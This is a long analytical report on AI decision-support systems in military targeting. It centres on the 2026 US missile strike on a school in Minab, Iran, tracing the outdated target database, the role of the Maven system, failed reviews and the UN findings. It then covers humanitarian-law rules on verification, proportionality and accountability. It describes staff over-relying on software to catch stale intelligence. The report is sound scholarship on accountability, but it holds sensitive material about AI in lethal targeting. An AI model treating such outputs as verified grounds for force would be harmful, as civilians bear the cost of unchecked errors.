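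Training can still help users notice omissions that trainers know about. A commander can learn to ask whether waiting is possible whenever a plan doesn't mention it, and an analyst can learn that a courtyard that looks empty on the screen may not be. Training is much less likely to reveal an assumption that the system learned from its data and that its developers haven't found. Warning users that such assumptions may exist doesn't show them which of today's 1,000 nominations to doubt. The useful decisions for that kind of uncertainty are whether to use the system for the task at all and whether to require evidence from a source independent of it. Someone more senior than the analyst usually makes those decisions.

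## The 2026 Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US intelligence still listed the building as part of a military base, which it had been years earlier. Several people reviewed the target before the attack, and apparently none doubted the listing.

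Much of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which The New Indian Express summarises together with other reporting.

### Casualties and responsibility

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the strike happened at around 10:45 a.m., when the school was in session. According to Outlook India, two missiles hit the school. Frightened children gathered around their teachers after the first missile hit, and the second killed even more people.

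Reported death tolls differ. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 and The Philadelphia Inquirer at least 175. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gave at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Later figures are lower. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an interview about an investigation by Drop Site News, gave at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. An October Bloomberg article, published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, gave more than 150, including at least 123 children.

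Some of the difference may come from confused reporting. Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* cites Iranian authorities for a count of 175 dead, 168 of them schoolgirls. But in OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026), Türk, the UN human rights chief, gave 168 as the combined figure for pupils, teachers and school staff, so Fakti's 168 may be that total, mistaken for the number of girls. An exact count was also difficult because, according to Outlook India, searchers recovered more than 1,000 human remains and body parts.

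President Trump at first blamed Iran without giving evidence, but Washington concluded within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Fakti's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had reached the same conclusion.

### How the target record went out of date

The school building once stood inside the IRGC compound. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also gained its own entrance, a playground and sports markings. It had a website and was active on social media.

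In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. This tool was not linked to the official database that US forces use to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times report. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

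The target database, MIDB, had weaknesses beyond the one lost note. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

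The missing link explains why the note was lost, but not why later reviewers failed to see what the analyst had seen. Old imagery, the usual explanation, may only partly account for this, because the images probably showed the wall. The New York Times reported that they were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the wall was at least three years old. More recent images might have shown clearer signs of a school, but someone who believes that a building belongs to a naval base can easily mistake a new wall for a security measure.

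The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB, labelled the school as a target and passed the information to US Central Command (CENTCOM), according to New York Times reporting cited by Gizmodo. CENTCOM officers used the agency's outdated data to create the strike coordinates, according to Futurism's account of the same reporting. In March, investigators did not "yet fully understand" how the bad information had been passed on, and they were also looking at the agency that examines satellite images for the military.

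### Reviews before the strike

The base was probably a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials describe a target list that the United States has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they would ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images.

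The former officials were describing usual practice, and it is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab. The practice also limits the software's value, because a person has to notice something before the software is used, and software that detects small changes is most useful when people have missed them.

US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it carried out this step.

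The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the operation, and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days. If 1,000 targets went through a final review within 48 hours, staff had to finish one about every three minutes (2,880 minutes / 1,000 targets). The time spent on each would depend on how many people worked in parallel, which nobody has reported. The rush may explain a hurried final review, but it can't explain why nobody corrected the entry in the years since 2019, when there was time to do so without delaying an attack.

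CENTCOM had also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the Minab site. The team might have missed the school too if it had relied on the same database. But its job was to look for civilians, so it had more reason than a targeting cell to check other sources.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders all handled the target. According to Bloomberg, investigators found high confidence throughout that it was military. If each group had taken the classification from the one before, their confidence added little evidence that it was correct.

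### What Maven is known to have done

CENTCOM used the Maven Smart System throughout the campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and proposed munitions and directions of attack. The Washington Post reported that the system also generated and ranked targets. Accounts differ on how many it generated on the first day. Military Times reported "hundreds of strike coordinates", while The Decoder reported about 1,000 targets suggested by the language model Claude.

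None of these reports establishes that AI nominated the school. AI probably did not discover the site as a target, because the military had already listed it, and Albergotti notes that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. But Maven could have taken the site from the old list, ranked it or matched it with a weapon. The New Indian Express reports that the listing entered Maven, which then helped set priorities for the operation, but no published record shows what the software did with this entry.

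There may be no record of the part AI software played in the Minab strike. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* recounts that after US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, an official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets, but CENTCOM later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. If CENTCOM didn't log the software's part in each strike, even an honest inquiry might not be able to answer that question.

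Bloomberg reported that some military personnel expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind potential targets. Palantir denies that its software caused the error, and says it is not responsible for the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir says was never its job. Palantir has since developed tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

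In this form of over-reliance, staff treat the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something has checked the record. It is easy to miss because they don't have to accept a wrong output. The missing no-strike list at Kunduz created a similar problem. Bloomberg's account, at least as others relay it, doesn't show how many people held this belief or whether they included those who reviewed the school.

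### Human error and reliance on AI

Albergotti's sources blame people, mainly the analysts who build target lists. They say the analysts either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Officials told The New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Bloomberg reported in September that investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

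These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The officials in March were mostly addressing whether software had picked out the school. The later finding is about whether people relied on software to catch their mistakes, which is also a human error. The officials' answer doesn't rule out that AI played a part in the attack, and the later finding doesn't show that an algorithm chose to bomb a school.

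Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer look at the imagery could have revealed the school. The point about searching is persuasive because Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps. But this argument applies only to a tool that someone has assigned to look for civilian uses. CENTCOM's targeting platform included a capable language model, and the school remained a target.

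Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts. Shanahan championed the software, so he has an interest in putting most of the blame on commands and staffing, but his criticism is consistent with the fact that nobody corrected the record for years.

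### The UN mission's finding

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported on 17 September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike. It called the strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission's three experts found that the school was clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. According to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. Their evidence included survivors' statements that the school was hit twice, media reports of the preliminary US inquiry, and the fact that no other party to the war has Tomahawks.

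The mission's account of the intelligence differs from the one in the American press. According to the Reuters report *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, published in The Straits Times, the mission found that US forces had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately. Both accounts could be true, since US forces could have had both an old entry about the building and a recent tip about the commander. The difference affects what lessons to draw, because linking the databases would have helped to correct the entry but wouldn't have shown where the commander was that morning.

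The mission also found more than negligence, concluding that the United States had directed the strike while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that confidence in the target was high at every stage, because people who are sure that a building is military don't usually believe they are taking such a risk. Both could be true if senior officials knew the database contained old entries and attacked without checking them, while nobody doubted this particular entry. The available accounts don't establish whether this happened.

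A State Department official said the United States gave the findings no credence. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions and should investigate the attack as a war crime.

### The unpublished Pentagon report

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March 2026. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review related to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-October, officials were telling Bloomberg that the investigation report had been nearly complete for several months and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The report does not seem to have been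 released by early December.

More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October, pressing him for answers about civilian casualties in Iran, including those at Minab. The House defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft would also compel its release. The House deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the inquiry isn't finished. Drop Site's Jeremy Scahill told NPR in October that the United States had announced no compensation for the families.

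### What reviewers could have seen

An imagery specialist could have seen the wall, the separate entrance and the playground, at least by comparing pictures from different years. The date of the imagery was presumably available, though no report describes what the screen showed. Anyone with internet access could have found the school's website. These uncertainties were visible in principle, but the reviewers were confident in the listing and so had little reason to look for them.

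Nothing in the target database pointed to the 2019 note, so anyone who worked only there would not have seen it. A lawyer or commander at the end of the process may also have been unable to tell that the earlier approvals all relied on the same classification. The staff who expected Maven to catch outdated records would not have learned from a screen without warnings that they were wrong.

Commanders could judge the list as a whole better than any single entry. They could have known that the database was old, that the civilian-harm team had one person left, and whether they had ordered the optional vetting. If one entry in 200 were as out of date as the one for Minab, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five such sites, and a commander could expect them to be there without knowing which ones they were. Someone had to order a fresh check of every fixed target near civilian buildings,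 including those everyone was sure about, because waiting for a reviewer to question the school's entry would not have exposed the error.

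## What the law requires when an output is uncertain

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has a rule for cases where someone doubts that a target is military. That rule would probably not have protected the school in Minab, because apparently nobody had that doubt. Attackers also have a separate duty to verify targets, however confident they are, and for users of decision support systems this duty is often more important than the rule on doubt.

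### The rules in Additional Protocol I

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it passes two tests. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge may therefore be a military objective while enemy tanks are approaching it but not a week later.

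Article 50(1) presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, and gives places of worship, houses and schools as examples. It would cover a school that might be housing troops, but its wording doesn't clearly cover an unidentified vehicle on a road.

The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the test concerns what the attacker could foresee, so the outcome alone can neither prove a violation nor excuse a reckless attack.

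Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists factors that affect what is feasible, including the urgency of destroying the target, how close civilians are, the danger to the attacker's forces and the available alternatives.

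In *A (Pre)cautionary Note About Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making*, Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser writing in a personal capacity, describes constant care as a duty of conduct. It concerns the effort people make and not only the result. She thinks the first step is to assess whether a system suits its task. The duty therefore applies well before an analyst sees a nomination, for example when a headquarters decides to use a detector in a new city.

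### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. They are still bound by customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as legally required.

| Rule | Article | Does it bind states outside the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Yes |
| Proportionality | 51, 57 | Yes |
| Precautions, including cancelling an attack | 57 | Yes, according to the ICRC |
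| Presumption of civilian status in doubt | 50, 52 | Disputed |
| Legal review of new weapons | 36 | Disputed |

The United States accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law but has long differed from the treaty on what to do when a target's status is in doubt. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* originally denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status, and warned that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. A revision in July 2023 moved closer to the treaty by telling commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

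The revised wording makes the presumption depend on what the information indicates, whereas under the treaty it depends on whether doubt remains. An 85% score might count as an indication and still leave doubt. But the practical difference may be small, because some parties to the treaty also read "doubt" narrowly. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption for persons applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption doesn't override a commander's duty to protect their troops.

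### One output: "85% likely to be an enemy vehicle"

Suppose a system reports that a vehicle outside a town is 85% likely to be the enemy's. Even if the score is well calibrated, the commander can't tell from it whether an attack would be lawful.

"Enemy vehicle" isn't a legal category. A working enemy tank is a military objective by its nature, but the law protects an enemy army's ambulance, and attacking a burnt-out tank may offer no military advantage.

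The label may also be out of date. If the image is 40 minutes old, the crew may have surrendered since, or the vehicle may have left and another taken its place. The score doesn't account for nearby civilians either. Attacking a tank beside a crowded bus stop raises the same question of proportionality whether the system's confidence score is 85% or 99%.

The score also does not show what the vehicle probably is if the label is wrong. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, describes a hypothetical weapon that identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull argues that a commander could reduce the risk by using the weapon at night, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools and choosing a smaller munition.

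His example concerns an autonomous weapon, but commanders can limit the use of a decision support system in the same way. His solution assumes that school buses are empty at night, which may be false in a town whose residents are using them to flee.

Whether another source is available matters most for the duty to verify. In the ICRC's view, commanders must assess available information from all sources, and relying solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a military objective is unlikely to satisfy this duty. Hinds adds that commanders must actively seek reasonably available information, and that a decision based on one system would be judged in light of everything else they could reasonably have obtained. She also recommends cross-checking against different kinds of intelligence.

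Suppose a drone could photograph the vehicle within five minutes. Its camera shows a gun turret on 90% of the enemy vehicles in the area and on 10% of the other objects that the system confuses with them, and the camera's errors are independent of the system's. If the photograph shows a turret, the probability that the vehicle is the enemy's rises from 85% to about 98% (0.765 / 0.78). If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 39% (0.085 / 0.22).

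A commander who could wait for the photograph but attacks without it has probably failed to do everything feasible, even if the vehicle turns out to be a tank. A crew under fire from that vehicle may have no time to wait, and the same 85% probability may then be enough for a lawful attack.

Checking a no-strike list doesn't replace the photograph. Hinds points out that these lists usually cover only objects that have special protection or are restricted by policy. Most civilian objects, including nearly every civilian vehicle, will never be on one, so being absent from the list doesn't suggest that an object is military.

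### How certain an attacker has to be

The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt rules out an attack. If any doubt at all did, almost no attack would be lawful, because intelligence is rarely complete. Trumbull's Lieber Institute article takes the common view that the law requires a reasonable, good-faith assessment based on the information that attackers have or should have, rather than absolute certainty.

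The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similar test in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. It held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the information available, that the person is a combatant. Under this test, an attacker doesn't need perfect proof but can't act on a hunch. The test doesn't settle whether 85% is enough.

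A numerical threshold would make decisions more consistent. Without one, an officer in one unit might approve a target at 70% while another rejects a similar target at 90%, and both could call their decisions reasonable. Investigators could also check a number more easily than a claim of good faith. Governments have set high standards in words rather than percentages. For strikes outside areas of active hostilities, a 2013 US presidential policy required "near certainty" that a terrorist target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. This policy was stricter than the law of war.

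The trouble with a single number is that the consequences of an error vary so much. Suppose someone tried to set the threshold purely by comparing costs and benefits. If a correct attack has value A and a mistaken one does harm H, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only when the probability p that the target is military satisfies:

p > H / (A + H)

If the harm is four times the value, p has to exceed 80%, and if it is 19 times the value, p has to exceed 95%. A mistaken attack on an empty truck and one on a full bus would need different thresholds, and there is no agreed unit for measuring A or H. The formula also isn't a legal test, because the law doesn't allow an attacker to target people it believes are civilians, however large the gain.

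A fixed threshold also doesn't account for whether the attacker could learn more. Attacking a target with a 96% chance of being military might break the law if a phone call could have settled the remaining doubt. A threshold that seems strict for one target can also permit many errors across a campaign. If each of 1,000 targets has a 95% chance of being military, about 50 of them probably aren't. International humanitarian law mostly assesses attacks one at a time, but a commander can foresee errors in the list as a whole, as commanders could have before Minab.

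A number is more useful as a minimum. A headquarters could bar staff from nominating any target below 90% and still require them to verify every target above it. But busy staff may come to treat 90% as permission to attack, which critics say happened with an earlier American number for civilian deaths.

### Numbers and proportionality

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value was the number of likely civilian deaths above which a commander had to seek higher-level approval for a strike. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, Dorsey (2025) argues that the cut-off influenced how much harm commanders considered acceptable, and that decision support systems could strengthen this effect. She reports that the Pentagon had dropped the cut-off from its doctrine by 2018, but that it still influences the practices of allied forces.

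Dorsey traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War, when the US military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score progress in villages by measures such as enemy presence and government control. Subjective inputs and manipulated data made the scores misleading. She sees a similar mistake when people treat proportionality as a calculation. No formula can determine when civilian harm is "excessive". Commanders can estimate deaths, but the law also requires them to consider injuries and damage to civilian objects, and Dorsey includes mental harm, displacement and lost livelihoods.

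She also argues that the attacker must take every feasible precaution before weighing proportionality, which is a final safeguard against the harm that remains. Suppose an attack on a depot beside a market would kill ten civilians at noon and none at midnight. If the depot will still be there at midnight, Article 57 may require the commander to wait, and there is no need to weigh ten deaths against the depot's value. But if the screen shows "10 expected deaths, limit 15", the commander may approve the noon attack without considering whether to wait.

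Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, cites an operator who told +972 Magazine that Israeli forces could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, without special permission, even if the strike killed 20 civilians. This is one person's account, but it describes the practice Dorsey fears, in which the same limit on civilian deaths is applied to many different attacks.

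One reply is that the cut-off was a procedural device for sending harder decisions to more senior people, not a definition of lawful harm. Dorsey acknowledges that the American military lawyer Geoffrey Corn describes it this way. Used like that, it could add a check. A commander still had to apply the law to a strike below the cut-off.

Another reply is that commanders need estimates to judge whether the expected harm is excessive, and that a damage model may reveal a risk to a building they had overlooked. Hinds considers modelling weapons effects one of the more suitable uses of these systems, partly because tests and simulations provide data. She also cites an argument that the law might require a force that has a decision support system to use it when feasible.

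In *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll argue that proportionality and AI decision support both build on cost-benefit analysis. This supports Dorsey's concern about quantification but makes her remedy less certain. If lawyers already weigh costs and benefits, giving the decision back to a person won't necessarily change the reasoning.

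Dorsey's technical claims are weaker than her legal ones. She writes that deterministic processing limits the ability of algorithmic systems to handle uncertainty. But she also describes these systems as probabilistic, and ensembles of models are designed to measure uncertainty. Part of her evidence that commanders could lose their skills comes from a study of doctors detecting cancer. The study makes the concern plausible but doesn't show how often the problem occurs in targeting.

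Her central point doesn't depend on these claims. Software may estimate that an attack will kill between 5 and 20 people, and a better model may narrow the range, but neither estimate shows whether those deaths would be excessive. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) summarises a similar conclusion by the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, that current systems cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires. A sensible display would give the estimate and list what the model leaves out, without marking the attack as proportionate.

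### Cancelling an attack and stopping a system

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Rule 19 of the ICRC's study of customary law contains the same duty, requiring parties to do "everything feasible" to stop such an attack. A crew may be able to hold its fire or divert a weapon, but it can't recall an artillery shell after firing it.

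Earlier approval doesn't remove this duty. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* explains that forces can't rely only on previous estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground. If a family walks into the courtyard after the commander has approved a strike, the earlier estimate is out of date.

New facts can become apparent only to people who receive them. A drone operator may see a family while the crew controlling the missile sees only a target number. The force therefore needs a fast way for the operator to reach the crew, and the crew needs authority to stop the attack without waiting for a new score from the system.

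The duty to cancel applies to a particular attack, not to the system that proposed it. Suppose a detector labels a vehicle "military truck", but the crew sees a red cross on it and calls off the strike. The same detector has nominated 40 other targets that have not yet been attacked. The error doesn't make it apparent that those targets are civilian, so it doesn't automatically require the commander to cancel all the attacks.

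The detector's label is no longer good evidence for vehicles that could be ambulances. The commander has to verify those targets in another way, and if no other way exists and real doubt remains, the attacks shouldn't go ahead. No article of the protocol sets an error rate at which a force must stop using a decision support system. But if the same error keeps happening, the duties to take constant care and to verify targets can make continued reliance on the detector unlawful, at least for that task. The force might still lawfully use it for other tasks, such as counting trucks at its own depot.

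### Whether weapons review applies

When states party to the protocol study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review could be valuable because it takes place before a system is in use and gives lawyers a reason to ask for test results.

It isn't settled whether the article covers decision support systems. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC would review systems built into weapon platforms as "means" of warfare, and systems that influence how forces use weapons as "methods". They add that states and experts haven't addressed the question systematically.

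The case for review is strongest when software is directly connected to a weapon. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes in which AI can automatically cue a weapon for the human user. Few people would call an ordinary weather forecast a method of warfare, although it may affect when an attack happens. A system that ranks people or buildings for attack is much more like the software that cues a weapon, because it influences whom or what the force attacks. Excluding it from review because a person makes the final decision would leave out software that may largely determine that decision.

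Lawyers reviewing a detector may find it lawful in open desert but unsuitable for a crowded town, and the force must then respect that distinction. The review may also become outdated when engineers retrain the model or lower its threshold. A state that doubts whether Article 36 applies to the software still has good reason to review it, because the state's duties under Article 57 apply to attacks that rely on the system, however lawyers classify it.

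### Responsibility when nobody knew of the flaw

Suppose a detector mistakes ambulances seen from above for military trucks because most of its training images showed ambulances from the side. The developers didn't notice the problem, and the testers used similar images. The commander relied on the test results, an analyst approved one of the misidentified ambulances as a target, and the strike killed two paramedics.

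Blanchard and Bruun identify two problems that could make it difficult to hold anyone accountable. Investigators may be unable to explain why a complex system produced its output, which is the "black box" problem. The system's behaviour also reflects decisions by many people over several years, which is the "many hands" problem. Good records can help with both problems.

In this case, though, perfect records might show that nobody had committed a crime. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilians "intentionally", and neither the developers nor an analyst who honestly mistook the ambulance for a military truck intended to attack paramedics.

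Some courts do not require proof that a defendant deliberately aimed to harm civilians. The judges in the Galić case held that recklessness could be enough but negligence could not, though lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough under the Rome Statute. A commander whose detector misidentifies an ambulance may have been unlucky or careless, but if they have read three reports of such errors and keep using the detector without further checks, a court might find that they knowingly took the risk.

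This gap in criminal responsibility existed before AI. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence staff wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav military supply office. A committee that advised the UN tribunal's prosecutor concluded in 2000 that the aircrew weren't responsible for being given the wrong target. The committee also considered it inappropriate to assign criminal responsibility to senior leaders, because another agency had given them the wrong information.

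Command responsibility covers some of these cases. Under Article 86(2) of the protocol, superiors can be responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and didn't take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The rule depends on a breach by a subordinate, and software isn't a subordinate in this sense. If the analyst has done nothing wrong, the rule may not apply to the commander either.

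But commanders remain responsible for their own decisions. A commander who orders staff to approve targets without looking at them can't blame the detector, and one who learns that staff are knowingly ignoring its errors has to intervene. Armed forces can also discipline people for carelessness that falls short of a war crime, as the US military did after Kunduz without bringing criminal charges.

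A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, contains a similar rule. A state that buys a system from a company still has to verify its own targets and can't transfer that duty to the supplier by contract.

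This form of responsibility is better suited to errors that many people share. At Minab, one analyst recorded the changes to the site in 2019, and others approved the attack in 2026 without seeing the record. Perhaps no single person knew enough to be guilty of a crime, but they all worked for the same state. A claimant could argue that the state didn't do everything feasible to verify its targets, because it had the information and failed to get it to the people choosing them.

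State responsibility still requires a violation. If everyone took all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake, the state may not have breached its duty to verify, and lawyers disagree about whether the attack would still violate the rule of distinction. Enforcement is also weak. International courts usually need a state's consent to hear a claim against it, and immunity often prevents victims from suing a foreign state in their own courts. States sometimes pay anyway. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

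## Weighing the harms of using a system against those of not using it

A lawful attack can still kill people who would have lived if the force had chosen its targets another way. Whether to use a decision support system therefore depends partly on what the force would do without one. People working without such a system also misread images and trust outdated records, so a fair comparison has to include those mistakes.

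### What a system could prevent

The case of the Minab school is probably the best argument for using more software. A program could have compared the whole target list with Iranian business listings overnight and found the school. Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, accept that decision support tools could reduce the risk to civilians if they help people gather and analyse such information faster and from more sources.

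Militaries can also use software to detect civilians instead of targets. Stewart and Hinds mention tools that would alert forces to civilians in an area or recognise protective emblems. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that analysing satellite images could help warn people in time to flee. A false alarm from such a tool may lead a crew to miss a target, which is a lesser harm than the civilian deaths that may follow when a system falsely reports a fighter.

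Software doesn't get tired, and fatigue contributed to the Kunduz strike. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of an Israeli targeting system, an intelligence officer identified as B. makes a similar argument about grief, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

But tired and grieving people still decide how to use the software. B. also said that superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days with too few, the army attacked people with lower scores. He said the machine "did it coldly", and that made it easier. This detachment may prevent some acts of revenge, but it may also remove the reluctance that makes someone check a target again.

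### Speed, scale, dependence and responsibility

In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians. The head of CENTCOM said there had been no time to develop a "pattern of life", which means watching an area to learn who is there and when. Stewart and Hinds point out that software can't shorten the watching, because a day of people's movements takes a day to observe. Older video of Kabul would not have shown how the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed those movements.

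Supporters reply that software saves time earlier in the process, which leaves more time to watch the target. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting, because people need time at every stage to understand a situation and think of alternatives. A planner who receives a finished plan misses much of that thinking. Still, if software cuts a day's planning to an hour, a commander can spend the rest of the day watching one house or attacking more houses. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, says the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

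A critic quoted in the NZ Herald argues that this speed, combined with looser limits on civilian deaths, raised the death toll. The Israeli military told the same reporters that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made targeting more accurate. Both could be right if the military means harm per strike and the critic means total harm.

Dependence on a system makes the comparison harder over time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a possible feedback loop in which more capable systems gradually displace human judgement. A force that replaces 45 of its 50 analysts with software, and later compares the software with the remaining five, will probably conclude that it can't do without the software, even if the software would have looked much less impressive beside the original 50.

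Responsibility for a death may also be divided among so many people that nobody is held accountable. Holland Michel argues in Just Security that a hidden flaw can leave no operator, designer or leader to blame. In his view, even a system that is right 99.9% of the time isn't good enough if the force can't explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases.

The embassy bombing in Belgrade left a similar gap in accountability without AI, so the gap is a weaker objection to using AI than it seems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person for each engagement. That could help if the person has time to investigate and the power to refuse, but otherwise it mostly decides in advance who will be blamed.

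### Chapa on evidence and facts

Suppose an officer checks a house carefully, finds no sign of civilians and approves an attack that kills a family in the cellar. Philosophers would call the attack permissible in the evidence-relative sense, because what the officer could know justified it. In the fact-relative sense, which takes all the facts into account, it was wrong if the target wasn't worth the family's lives. The evidence-relative judgement matters for deciding whether to blame the officer, and the fact-relative one for describing what happened to the family.

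In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (2022), Joseph Chapa, then at the US Department of the Air Force, applies this distinction to weighing civilian harm against military gain. He imagines a commander with two plans for the same objective. The commander expects plan A to kill 10 civilians and plan B to kill 100, and believes that the objective justifies 10 deaths but not 100. The commander therefore chooses A, but the two estimates were swapped, and 100 civilians die.

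Chapa argues that even when a commander couldn't have known which plan would do less harm, armed forces can change what their commanders know. Commanders with better predictions will more often choose the plan that actually does less harm, so before anyone faces the decision, armed forces must reduce, as far as feasible, the uncertainty that their AI systems add.

In an invented example, option A is expected to kill 10 people and option B 100, but such estimates are the wrong way round in one case in five. Choosing A then kills 28 people on average (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100). A check that always showed which option would kill fewer people would reduce the average to 10. The commander may be blameless with or without the check, but a force that could have provided it and didn't is responsible for an average of 18 avoidable deaths per decision.

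This is the most persuasive part of Chapa's argument, because otherwise a force could keep its officers blameless by keeping them ignorant. An analyst who sees the label "fighter" may reasonably believe it, but whoever lowered the threshold for that label without telling the analyst doesn't have the same excuse.

The argument is less convincing about what better information will achieve, because Chapa assumes that commanders intend to keep civilian harm proportionate. Commanders can also use a reliable error rate to decide how many mistakes to accept, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender.

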